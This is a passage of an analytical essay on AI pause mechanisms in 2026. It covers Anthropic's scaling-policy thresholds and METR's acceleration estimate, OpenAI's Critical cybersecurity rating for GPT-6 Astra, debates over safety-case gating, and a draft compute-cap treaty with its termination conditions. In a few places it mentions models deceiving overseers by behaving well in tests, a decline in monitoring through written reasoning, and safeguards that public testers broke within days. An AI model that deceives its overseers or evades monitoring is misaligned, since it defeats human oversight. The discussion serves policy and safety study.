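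The same reasoning leads both developers to race in the two-developer game, and it is sound if the others really would continue. But the old promise was still useful, because a company that has publicly bound itself to stop gives its rivals a reason to believe that it will, and gives a government a rule it could extend to every developer. A promise that lapses whenever a competitor is careless is less useful for both purposes. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before keeping it had harmed the company in that way.

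In April 2026, Anthropic clarified in its policy that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Under the revised text, it would "strongly consider" doing so in cases that the two commitments do not cover. But a company is always free to stop its own work, so saying this gives others no reason to expect that it will.

The July revision changed the threshold but kept the consequence the same. Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace of progress stayed constant or fell because other sources of progress were running out. The threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway acceleration, and a steady trend might well stay steady. Still, under this rule AI could do most of a company's research without the company ever reaching the threshold.

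### How the frameworks score

By late 2025, twelve companies had published such frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores each one on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a reason and a quotation from the framework for each score. Under the paper's benchmark, a company states the greatest risk it will accept, as a probability and severity of harm. It also sets the protection required at each warning level and commits to pausing if it cannot provide that protection.

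Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from companies not adopting practices that others already use. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for pausing development, and that it is often unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. With such wording, an outsider cannot predict whether a company will stop, or establish afterwards that it should have. The scores are limited because the benchmark comes from much older industries, scoring involves judgement, and the assessors checked whether the document contained a commitment, which reveals little about what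 the company does. Anthropic's 34% also applies to an earlier version of its policy, which still contained the commitment to pause.

The law may encourage companies to make vague promises. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A promise to consider stopping is much harder to break than a promise to stop at a measurable threshold.

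### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra, a document describing the model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a web browser and an operating system kernel, and built working attacks on them. The system card also reported that overseers had become substantially less able to monitor the model through its written reasoning, which is one way to catch misbehaviour.

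If the April 2025 wording still applied, OpenAI had to halt development until it had specified safeguards for a Critical model that would work both during development and after release. OpenAI does seem to have stopped something, since Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* that Astra "was paused a month ago for triggering safety protocols". Pausing training or internal use for a month would have cost OpenAI far more than the sales lost by delaying release, and would have come much closer to what the framework describes.

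OpenAI then released Astra with restrictions, which the Japanese outlet ITmedia NEWS described in *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026). OpenAI limited the available version to defensive uses and opened the stronger cyber functions in stages through Daybreak, its programme for defenders. On 5 November it introduced a specialised model for security teams in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. On 17 November, 75 days after the first Critical model, it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which also rates GPT-6.2 Astra Critical.

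A defender of the framework can argue that this is how an if-then commitment should work, since the company found the dangerous ability through testing and held the model back until it had restricted access. But OpenAI itself set the threshold, ran the tests and decided that its safeguards were sufficient, and it announced all this together with the product. Restricting customer access also does not prevent someone from stealing the model, or the model from misbehaving inside the company, which is why the Critical level was supposed to trigger safeguards during development.

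Rating Astra as Critical counts in OpenAI's favour, because the company had a commercial reason to conclude that it fell just short of that threshold.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic's threshold is much harder to test for than a working cyberattack. The company can reach it in two ways. One is a model that could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times their cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which Anthropic defines as follows:

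- It observes or expects progress at double the previous rate. It measures this against the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also against the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- AI doing research or engineering is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling.
- Continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

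Doubling here means achieving two years of progress in one. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times the compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency, for a ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling the rate of progress is harder than doubling researchers' productivity. If progress rose with the square root of research effort, twice the effort would speed it up by only about 41%, and doubling the pace would take four times the effort.

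In an eleven-week study inside Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and the use of AI. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8). METR took no payment for the work.

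Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. On the 1.9 estimate, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. The evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

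Outsiders cannot check most of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could accelerate other AI developers. That is a reasonable concern, since a report that helped rivals speed up would defeat its own purpose. But it means that the best evidence on whether a company has crossed the threshold is also what the company has most reason to keep secret. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) suggested that Congress should demand the full report.

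The redactions mattered in an earlier case too. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but judged it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. In May, METR had found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was weak evidence about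 risk.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. When the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, more careful arithmetic will not show whether a company has met the threshold, so somebody has to decide, and in this case Anthropic did. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company stated in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models and its overall pace, not on what it had seen from current models. One day earlier, in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said that the model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the filing concerned the company's future progress.

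The policy is right to count expected acceleration. Benchmarks show a faster pace only after the research behind the new models is finished, so a trigger that waits for the results will be late. Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to verify than measurements. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

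The policy then mostly required more security and scrutiny. Anthropic's plan for this threshold includes ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and internal attacks on its safeguards. The plan also includes logging all critical AI development and having AI systems search the logs for suspicious behaviour. Anthropic had already launched the security projects by April and met its goal for the internal attacks in October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. If a risk report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and may publish criticism.

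None of these measures is a halt. The commitment for a company in the lead could apply, since Anthropic expects such a model, but only with clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one. That evidence would be hard to find because OpenAI and Google are releasing models of similar strength. The commitment for safe competitors requires strong evidence about every rival's safety, which is no easier to get. Anthropic's waiting period before a new model may do AI research is separate and is not in the July policy.

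Anthropic did not announce a halt. It said it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish further reports. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so investors learned of it from a filing and the public heard about it secondhand from people who read filings. On the public evidence, the company broke no promise. But its 2025 policy, which also had a threshold for dramatic acceleration, would have required it to have the matching safeguards in place or stop training.

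### Whether a safety case should decide when to stop

Some people in the industry want to make these voluntary gates the main way to pace AI development. Before deploying a model, a company would have to convince outside auditors that the model would not cause harm or escape human control. If the auditors were not convinced, development would halt until the company addressed their concerns. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, an article for the AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) argues that this is the wrong method for now.

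His first objection holds even if the auditors never make a mistake. He imagines a magic box that correctly reports whether deploying a given model would do direct harm, and argues that stopping only on its advice would still be a bad plan. A company that comes close to building a dangerous model has methods worth stealing, and a thief can use them even if the company never deploys anything. Waiting is also risky. A driver heading for a cliff should brake before he reaches the edge, even if he knows exactly where it is, because the brakes may work more slowly than he expects. Other countries will find it hard to believe a promise to stop later, but they can see the sacrifice a company makes by slowing down now. If deployment triggers scrutiny, companies will have a reason to deploy less and to run fewer tests that might show bad behaviour.

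The second objection, from Westover, is that nobody currently knows how to make a compelling case, even in theory, that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Stelling and colleagues list the usual arguments: the model lacks the dangerous ability, controls would prevent harm, or the model would not attempt it. The first is the easiest to support, but a company can no longer use it once the model crosses the threshold. The other two depend on judgements made under heavy commercial pressure to continue. Westover expects companies to go on dangerously with a stamp of approval. He would rather have immediate limits, for example on using recent models for AI research, while researchers develop better ways to assess risk.

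The best argument for stopping only on evidence of danger is that such a policy has no downside while systems are safe. An immediate limit delays medicines and other benefits whether or not the next model is dangerous, and it uses up public patience that might be needed in a later emergency. Karnofsky gives this reason for if-then commitments in general. A government that doubts the danger may also accept a conditional stop when it would refuse an immediate pause.

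A gate pauses development only when assessors find a system dangerous. Whether this is better than pausing now depends on how many dangerous systems the assessors catch. Let p be the probability that the next system is dangerous, D the harm it would do, C the loss from a pause, and s the share of dangerous systems that the assessors stop. Pausing now means a loss of C. A gate that never stops a safe system has an average loss of p × [sC + (1 − s)D]. With invented values of 10% for p, 10 for C and 1,000 for D, that loss is about 6 if the assessors catch 95% of dangerous systems and about 21 if they catch 80%. The gate is better than pausing now only if they catch more than about 91%. This example favors the pause because it assumes that pausing removes the danger completely. If pausing only postpones the danger, the gate can miss more dangerous systems and still be the better choice.

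The two cases of 2026 suggest that this share varies with the danger. A gate for cyber ability can have a fairly reliable trigger, because a working attack on a browser is visible evidence, and OpenAI's testers found it before release. Judging the safeguards is harder. It is also harder to tell whether research has doubled in speed, and experts with access to confidential data could not agree. It is harder still to tell whether a model would deceive its overseers, since a deceptive model might also behave well in the test. Westover's second objection is strongest for such models, and a mistake with them could be impossible to undo.

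His list of reasons to act includes security failures at AI companies and an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He thinks these already show that development at full speed is unsafe. A supporter of safety cases who agreed would have to conclude that an honest review would block development today, so for now the two would recommend much the same thing. They would still disagree about whether real auditors would block it.

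In both 2026 cases the company judged itself, so neither is a fair test of a danger threshold with independent auditors. The outside auditors that companies have agreed to hire under the White House accord could provide that independence. They would also need the power to stop a training run. Otherwise, a company that disagreed with their findings could publish its reply and continue the run.

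## A draft treaty that caps computing power, and how it would end

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would let inspectors stop a training run. Its four authors are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose staff expect superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. An earlier draft, Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The newer draft has fifteen articles with a commentary on each. It puts numbers on most of its obligations, though Scher and colleagues call many of these numbers guesses.

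The halt would begin when the treaty entered into force, whatever the best models could do by then. It would cover large training runs and research into better methods.

### Which training runs the treaty would ban

The draft has a stricter limit for further training of a finished model than for training a new one from scratch.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Training a new model | Further training of an existing model |
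|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | Free | Free |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | Allowed with approval and monitoring | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | Allowed with approval and monitoring | Banned |
| Above 10^24 | Banned | Banned |

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies, so the draft lets people keep using existing models and bans only large modifications to them. For new models, the ban starts at about a twentieth of GPT-4's estimated training compute and a tenth of the limit PauseAI proposed.

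Suppose a company owns 2,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that the draft uses as its unit of computing power. Each chip performs about 10^15 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic at half its top speed, so together they perform about 2 × 10^18. They pass 10^22 FLOP after 83 minutes, 10^23 after about 14 hours and 10^24 after just under six days. If the company wants to train a new language model for 20 days, the run would use about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which the draft treaty would prohibit.

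A five-day training run of 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP could go ahead with permission. The company would first have to show its code, its data and its estimate of the total FLOP to the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's technical agency. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, after checking that the code used only techniques on an approved list. During training, the agency could ask for copies of the unfinished model, and it could order a pause if it saw worrying abilities. If the company wanted to improve an existing model instead, it would have to stop training after 14 hours.

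The agency could exempt specialised work such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, even above 10^24 FLOP.

### Finding the chips and checking their use

Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that its government had declared to the agency. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares such a cluster with that of a well-funded university laboratory. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them. At the speeds in the example, 16 chips reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but take two years to reach 10^24. Someone who secretly combined ten such clusters could reach 10^24 in 73 days, which is one reason the draft also restricts research on training across scattered sites.

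Governments would find the biggest sites quickly, because a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city. Smaller sites would be harder to find. Under one article, governments have 120 days to locate and consolidate every cluster above the limit, but the search for clusters of 16 to 100 chips is expected to take two years, according to an appendix. Smuggled chips are a bigger worry. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 in one place could complete a banned run in under three hours.

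Inspectors would also have to find out what the declared chips are doing. With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than running a finished model did, so slow cables could prevent training and leave the models usable. This check may not keep working, because researchers at DeepMind have trained models over connections about a hundred times slower, with comparable results (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*). If the agency cannot get enough assurance about how a facility is using its chips, the draft requires the operator to switch them off.

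A government that suspects a secret site can request a challenge inspection, and once the treaty's Executive Council approves it, the host must grant access within 24 hours. But the council acts only by consensus, so its founding members, the United States and China, could each block an inspection of their own territory. They are also the two countries best placed to build superintelligence in secret. Blocking an inspection would arouse suspicion, and each country would still have its own satellites and intelligence services, which the other promises not to interfere with. The draft also offers asylum to whistleblowers.

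### The treatment of states that stay out

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The draft therefore aims for worldwide membership, although only the two founders would have a vote at first. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

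The main incentive to join is access to hardware. Only members could own large clusters or buy AI chips freely, while sales to anyone else would be refused by default. This could work because a few companies control the supply. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced processors, on machines that only ASML produces. Taiwan's status complicates a treaty that includes China. The paper suggests that Taiwan could declare itself bound without signing, as it has done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Outsiders could still rent computing power in member countries, where inspectors would monitor its use.

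If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, any member could take what the draft calls Protective Actions. Members should try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first, except in an emergency. After that they could sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, attack the data centre. The authors cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent.

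The attacking state needs "credible evidence" but no prior permission. The council reviews the action afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so it could not find either founder at fault without that founder's agreement. The draft forbids annexation and regime change, and requires the attacking state to announce what would make it stop. These limits are sensible, but a smaller country might reasonably fear that one of the founders would use the treaty as a pretext for an attack.

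### Why the authors would stop before dangerous systems exist

Unlike the Existential Risk Observatory, Scher and colleagues would limit training without waiting for AI safety institutes to judge the risks unacceptable. Nobody can reliably predict how much training will produce a dangerous ability, so they would rather risk setting the limit needlessly low than risk a fatal outcome by setting it too high.

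They also argue that an early halt is much easier to police. As long as no existing model could cause a catastrophe, governments need only prevent new training. Once somebody has trained a model that could, every copy in use is a hazard, and inspectors have to check that nobody is using it to design a weapon, for example, which is harder than checking that a data centre is not training a new model. A model that can do AI research is worse still, because it can discover methods that make up for the missing hardware. They also think that secret facilities probably did not exist in 2025, but that delay gives governments time to build them and lets chips spread to more places.

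This reasoning was more convincing when the paper was written. The paper observed that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance research towards superintelligence. Since then, METR has attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to help from AI, and OpenAI has rated two of its models Critical for cybersecurity. A treaty signed in December 2026 would ban training their successors but leave these models running, under an inspection system designed for weaker ones. The paper warned of this problem and said that controls on the use of models would have to be more invasive, but it did not include a draft of them.

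Stopping early would also restrict safety research. Researchers could not study systems stronger than existing ones without an exemption, and many techniques for making models safer are themselves training methods, which would have to be on the approved list. Scher and colleagues doubt that a short pause would be enough, though some people hope it would be because AI will soon do alignment research itself. In their view, early systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones may not be trustworthy. They may be right, but if so, researchers confined to weaker models may also make slow progress, and the halt would be long. Scher and colleagues expect it might last decades.

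### How better methods erode a fixed limit

Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds every year, based on a 2024 estimate of past progress. At that rate, a training run at the legal cap of 10^24 FLOP would be equivalent to GPT-4's after about 2.8 years and to Grok-3's after about 5.6.

To keep AI abilities constant, governments would have to cut every limit by two thirds each year. The limit of 16 chips would shrink to a single H100 in about two and a half years. Inspectors would soon have to monitor home computers, which the authors consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer alone, the network design behind today's language models, reduced the compute required by a factor of 7.2.

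That is why the draft restricts research on methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and on the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The agency would decide which of this research to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Nobody in a member country could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. The closest precedent is a 1946 American law that made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even in private. The courts have never settled whether that is constitutional.

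To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of them critical. That is few enough to track, but they admit that a handful of people with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI unnoticed. Tracking people will also reveal less as AI systems do more of the research.

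The agency would therefore test models from the monitored range to see whether abilities were rising anyway. Its head could tighten the limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both founders approved it. The authors value the consensus rule because it makes the treaty harder to weaken, but it also makes the treaty harder to strengthen. A government that wanted the treaty to fade could refuse every cut to the limits while methods improved.

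### Other ways to set the threshold

Al Ramiah and colleagues, including Joep Meindertsma of PauseAI, compared several measurements that could trigger a pause. They chose total training compute because it is objective, a regulator can apply it before training begins, and the EU's AI Act already uses it.

A limit on operations per second applies to the hardware instead of the training run. An inspector can check it while the chips are idle, but a slow cluster can still complete a large run given enough time. The paper mentions 10^20 operations per second and a total of 10^25 operations as figures that regulatory proposals often use. These limits are far from equivalent, since a cluster at that speed, about 100,000 H100s, could reach 10^25 FLOP in 28 hours. Scher and colleagues limit both quantities and choose much lower numbers, so that a cluster too small to require monitoring would need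 two years to break the ban.

Memory speed and the bandwidth between chips show how much computing a cluster can do in practice, because processors often sit idle until data arrives. Al Ramiah and colleagues consider these measurements too complex and variable to serve as a clear trigger, but useful in an investigation.

Tests of a model's abilities come closest to measuring the danger itself, but they detect only the dangers that somebody thought to test for. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using a broad set of tests to adjust the compute limit. For example, if a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP achieved scores that used to require 10^24, the regulator could halve the cap. This corrects well for better methods, but only after somebody has trained the more efficient model. They therefore want a substantial safety margin, and they leave the choice of tests to later research. They also want regulators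 to be able to act quickly, as the European Commission can when it updates the AI Act's threshold without a full vote of Parliament. The draft treaty's veto makes lasting changes much harder.

They also describe ways to build the limit into the chips. Under offline licensing, a chip stops or slows down after a set number of operations unless an authority renews its licence. Governments could start a pause by not renewing licences. The software could be ready within a year, but a well-funded developer might tamper with it, and a tamper-proof version would take several years of research. A developer might also evade limits on single chips by splitting a run into many small parts.

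### What would end the draft treaty

The draft treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues discuss when to lift its restrictions only in the accompanying report, where they write that the conditions may include a field of alignment research with years of success, an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under worldwide monitoring. Under the treaty, the United States and China can amend its text whenever both agree. A conference reviews it every three years, and other members may recommend changes but have no vote. The two countries could therefore raise the cap even if nobody had solved alignment.

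A member can leave on twelve months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. During that year, it would have to give up or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A government leaving to build superintelligence would be very unlikely to cooperate. The paper suggests that the founders could install switches in each other's data centres that would shut them down permanently, but the draft treaty does not include this.

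### How earlier treaties ended

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines in much more detail how such an agreement would end. He assumes that China and the members of NATO have agreed to cap training compute, that a few weaker states remain outside, and that a signatory that cheats would lose little except its reputation. He distinguishes a termination condition, which ends the agreement, from the broader category of relaxation conditions, which allow the cap to rise. He surveyed the main arms and environmental treaties for precedents.

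| Treaty | Duration | How a state can leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least about 14 years | Two years' notice, without giving a reason | Several parties violated it, and Japan gave notice |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, later made indefinite | Extraordinary events | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, which many members do not recognise |
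| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Extraordinary events | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Extraordinary events, with three months' notice | Nobody has left, but members accuse each other of violations |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, 1985, and Montreal Protocol, 1987 | No end date | One year's notice, after the first four years | Nobody has left |
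| START, on nuclear arsenals, 1991 | 15 years, with a possible extension of five | Extraordinary events, with six months' notice | Later agreements replaced it, and the last of them has expired |
| Paris Agreement on climate change, 2015 | No end date | One year's notice, after the first three years | The United States left, rejoined and gave notice again |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | Extraordinary events, with twelve months' notice | No state with nuclear weapons has signed |

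Finke found that none of them has criteria for ending the whole treaty. They set a date or deal with a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

The Biological Weapons Convention doesn't define when it would be safe to resume making biological weapons, because its parties never planned to. Most people who want to cap AI training do expect the cap to rise one day, so the naval and missile treaties are closer precedents. Those treaties limited the quantity or design of things that the parties intended to keep. They ended when their terms expired, when a member left, or when negotiators replaced them.

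### Finke's four tests

Finke judges possible conditions by four tests. A condition is accurate if it holds only when the risks have fallen, even if companies try to satisfy it on paper or opponents of AI try to keep it from being met. It preserves sovereignty if a state that changes its mind has a plausible way out. It is verifiable if everyone can agree on whether it holds. It has precedent if similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties. He ranks the tests in that order, assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

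| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
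| Conditions that a new body sets later | Not applicable | High | Not applicable | Medium |

If the agreement set no condition for ending, the signatories could still end it by unanimous consent. Finke grades the precedent for this option as medium in his table but low in his text. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but developers who expect the agreement to lapse would use the time to prepare to race. A withdrawal clause protects a government whose interests have changed, but it has little to do with whether AI has become safer.

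A period without incidents seems to deserve less than a medium grade for accuracy. Finke himself calls it weak evidence, since safe use of the systems the cap permits reveals little about stronger ones. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also deliberately cause an incident. The creation of a global AI project is easy to observe, but states may never agree to create an organisation that could become more powerful than they are. The project would also need its own rules for when to proceed.

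Finke uses "preparedness" to mean both safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI. It is the only condition graded high for accuracy, and the hardest to define. The signatories could appoint a council of experts to estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the cap, but governments might reject its estimate. They could instead require mathematical proof that a system is safe, but many developers consider such proof unattainable.

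A practical test of safeguards is more realistic, but Finke's example shows how it can mislead. Testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If the treaty had required only the first test, it would have raised the cap based on safeguards that failed within a week.

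### Four months' notice or twelve

Finke recommends that a state should be able to leave the agreement on four months' notice. He imagines a country outside the agreement that was once far behind but now has enough chips for a training run at the legal limit and has started building a data centre for them. The signatories need to be free to respond before it catches up. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale frontier data centre takes twelve months, but the fastest completed construction took about four, so he chose four. That would be at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements. He would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

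The calculation assumes a cap about as large as a training run that fills a frontier data centre. Under the limits Scher and colleagues propose, 2,000 chips would reach the cap in six days. These chips would draw about 1.4 megawatts, less than 1/500 of the power Finke's data centre uses, and a country could probably install them in under four months. Finke acknowledges that construction could be faster if the agreement restricted smaller data centres.

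The notice periods also differ because they have opposite purposes. Finke wants a signatory to be able to leave before an outsider overtakes it, while Scher and colleagues want the remaining members to have time to see the leaver's data centres dismantled. A short period makes the agreement easier both to join and to abandon. If governments could monitor chips worldwide, as the draft treaty requires, they would detect an outsider's project early, and the case for a short period would be much weaker.

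### Whether five years and a new body answer the question

Finke recommends that the agreement last five years. During that time, the signatories would establish an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the cap, which would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society. These conditions would need the signatories' approval. If the signatories could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two more years or let it end.

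Finke's model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments committed to research on the ozone layer but set no binding limits on emissions. They set those limits two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI moves much faster, Finke would set the limits first and leave only the conditions for relaxing them until later.

This settles who drafts the conditions, who approves them and by when, all of which the Statement on Superintelligence left open. It still leaves open what evidence would show that further development is safe enough. Finke ranks accuracy above his other tests, but he cannot judge the accuracy of his own recommendation because the conditions do not exist yet. There is a good reason to wait before writing them, because after five years under a cap, negotiators would know how fast safety research advances without larger models, which they can now only guess.

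But postponing the decision favours whoever prefers the default. Under Finke's plan, a government that wants to resume development can reject every proposed condition and every extension until the agreement expires. Under the draft treaty, either founder can keep the limits forever by refusing to change them. In Ord's terms, Finke proposes a pause, and Scher and colleagues propose a moratorium.

Five years is also a long time for a cap without restrictions on research, the kind Finke assumes. Better methods could largely undo the cap by the time the signatories negotiate how to relax it. If methods improve threefold every year, a legal training run at the end will achieve as much as one 243 times larger would have at the start. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would then allow the equivalent of 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, more than Epoch AI's estimate for training Claude Opus 4.

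Finke expects the cap to rise in steps, so negotiators could settle part of the question before anyone signs. They could decide what would justify raising the cap from 10^24 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP without knowing what would make superintelligence safe. For instance, they could require a year of inspections without a serious violation and a public test of the safeguards on the best legal models. If the larger models then behaved badly, the signatories could refuse the next increase. This would work only while the models were weak enough for people to recover from a mistake, and the signatories would still have to decide when that was no longer true.

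## The 2026 appeals by AI companies and their staff for the option to slow down

The draft treaty has detailed terms, but no government supports it. Three appeals that came out of the AI companies between June and September 2026 have the support of chief executives and more than a thousand employees, but they leave out most of the terms.

### Anthropic's offer to slow down if others do

*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic's research institute published on 4 June 2026, is mostly evidence that AI already speeds up AI development. By May, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

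People still had an advantage in deciding what to try next, but it was shrinking. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen poorly, and asked its models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the model's idea to the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. The sample favors the models because it includes only poor human choices. When the researcher's choice had been strong, the models' ideas were rated better only about 20% of the time.

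In their piece, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark concluded that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, so that society and alignment research could keep up. The institute promised to do research with others and to help build the systems a credible pause would need. These would let developers confirm that their rivals had stopped and that nobody was secretly using the pause to get ahead. If such systems existed, Anthropic wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

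This is a prediction about the company's own conduct, and it depends on systems that nobody has built. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which it revised a month later, requires a delay in two situations, neither of which is a verified pause by its rivals.

Every company could keep a promise of this kind without anyone slowing down. If five companies each promise to stop training once the other four have verifiably stopped, none has to stop first. They could avoid this problem with a contract that takes effect on a fixed date once all five have signed, with inspectors already in place. Anthropic's offer has no such date and does not define "at or near the frontier". If the phrase covers a Chinese company six months behind, that company can prevent the pause by continuing to train.

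Anthropic acknowledged that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that a company that secretly continued while others paused could take the lead. Governments have verified arms agreements before, but they took decades to build the necessary equipment and trust. One company could pause immediately, but Anthropic thinks this would only change who is in front. That is probably too pessimistic, since rivals who learn from the leader's models would have less to learn from. Anthropic also wrote that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but it did not propose any of these specifics.

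OpenAI had argued for a different approach in a report it published the day before, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but in September its stated position was close to Anthropic's. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that OpenAI would support compatible international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop" (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). He also wanted shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement, which would be needed for any agreement to slow or stop when that progress reached a set point.

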